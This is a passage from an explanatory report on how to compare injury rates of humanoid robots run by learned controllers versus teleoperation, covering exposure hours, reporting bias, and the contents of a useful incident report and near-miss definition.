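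A fair comparison of injuries needs the hours that each kind of controller spent near people. Suppose learned controllers injured 10 people in 10,000 hours and teleoperated robots injured 30 in 100,000 hours. The learned controllers injured fewer people but had the higher injury rate, at one per 1,000 hours compared with one per 3,333 under teleoperation. Even this comparison would be unfair if the teleoperated robots were lighter or worked in emptier rooms.

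The known incidents are not a representative sample. People film a robot that throws dishes in a restaurant, but the public may never learn of one that passes 2 cm from an engineer's face in a closed laboratory. Wen's collection of humanoid accidents has the same problem, since half of them come from online videos. Lawsuits reveal incidents only when someone is willing to sue a former employer.

The makers who told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no serious injury by a humanoid may well be right. But a company can know only about incidents reported to it, and their statement leaves out minor injuries, near misses and how many hours the robots worked near people. If humanoids had worked near people for a total of 1 million hours without a serious injury, the rule of three would put the rate below about one per 333,000 hours, with 95% confidence. If the total were 10,000 hours, the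 limit would be about one per 3,300 hours.

### What a useful incident report would contain

Existing reporting systems were not designed to answer these questions. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* notes that there are no standard codes for robot injuries and that injury databases lack detail on how the injuries happened. When Layne's study came out, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate codes for robots. Such codes would make accidents easier to count but would not by themselves identify which controller was running.

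OSHA's reporting rule also covers only employees with severe injuries, so it would not apply to a child at a show, a diner in a restaurant or an engineer whom a robot narrowly missed. Wider databases can include disputed allegations. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, summarises Gruendel's claims in AI-generated text. The summary clearly presents them as claims, but anyone who only counted entries could mistake one for a confirmed accident.

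A report that could help to compare controllers would need at least the following:

- **Control:** which program or person was choosing the movements, which program was keeping the robot balanced, the software versions, and any handover in the previous minute.
- **Movement:** the robot's speed, load and distance from the person, and the contact force if it touched them.
- **Protection:** which barriers, speed limits and safety functions were active, whether a stop was triggered, and how long the robot took to come to rest.
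- **Activity:** whether the robot was doing normal work, giving a demonstration, undergoing a test or receiving maintenance.
- **People:** whether the person was a trained worker, a visitor or a child, what injury they had, and whether they knew that the robot could move.
- **Exposure:** how many hours the same kind of robot had worked near people under each controller, including hours without incidents.
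- **Status:** whether each fact came from the robot's log, a witness, the company or an independent investigator.

Most of the technical details of an accident or near miss already pass through the robot's computers. A recorder could save the 30 seconds before and after every emergency stop, protective stop or unexpected contact, much as many cars save data around a crash. The recorder should keep working if the main computer fails, and the company should not be able to edit the recorded data. In homes, the recorder could save distances and joint positions without keeping video.

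Near misses need a measurable definition, so that reporting doesn't depend on how alarmed someone felt. One option is to count every unplanned movement that brings part of the robot closer to a person than its stopping distance. With an automatic stop, the arm in the earlier example needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If it unexpectedly came within 20 cm of someone's head at that speed, the company would have to report the movement even if the arm then turned away.

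Companies have little reason to volunteer such reports when their competitors don't. A regulator could require them from every company and publish the totals alongside hours of use. Employees also need a way to report close calls without going through their managers. In US aviation, pilots and mechanics can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which does not enforce the safety rules. A similar body for robots could collect accounts of close calls before anyone had to go to court to make them public.
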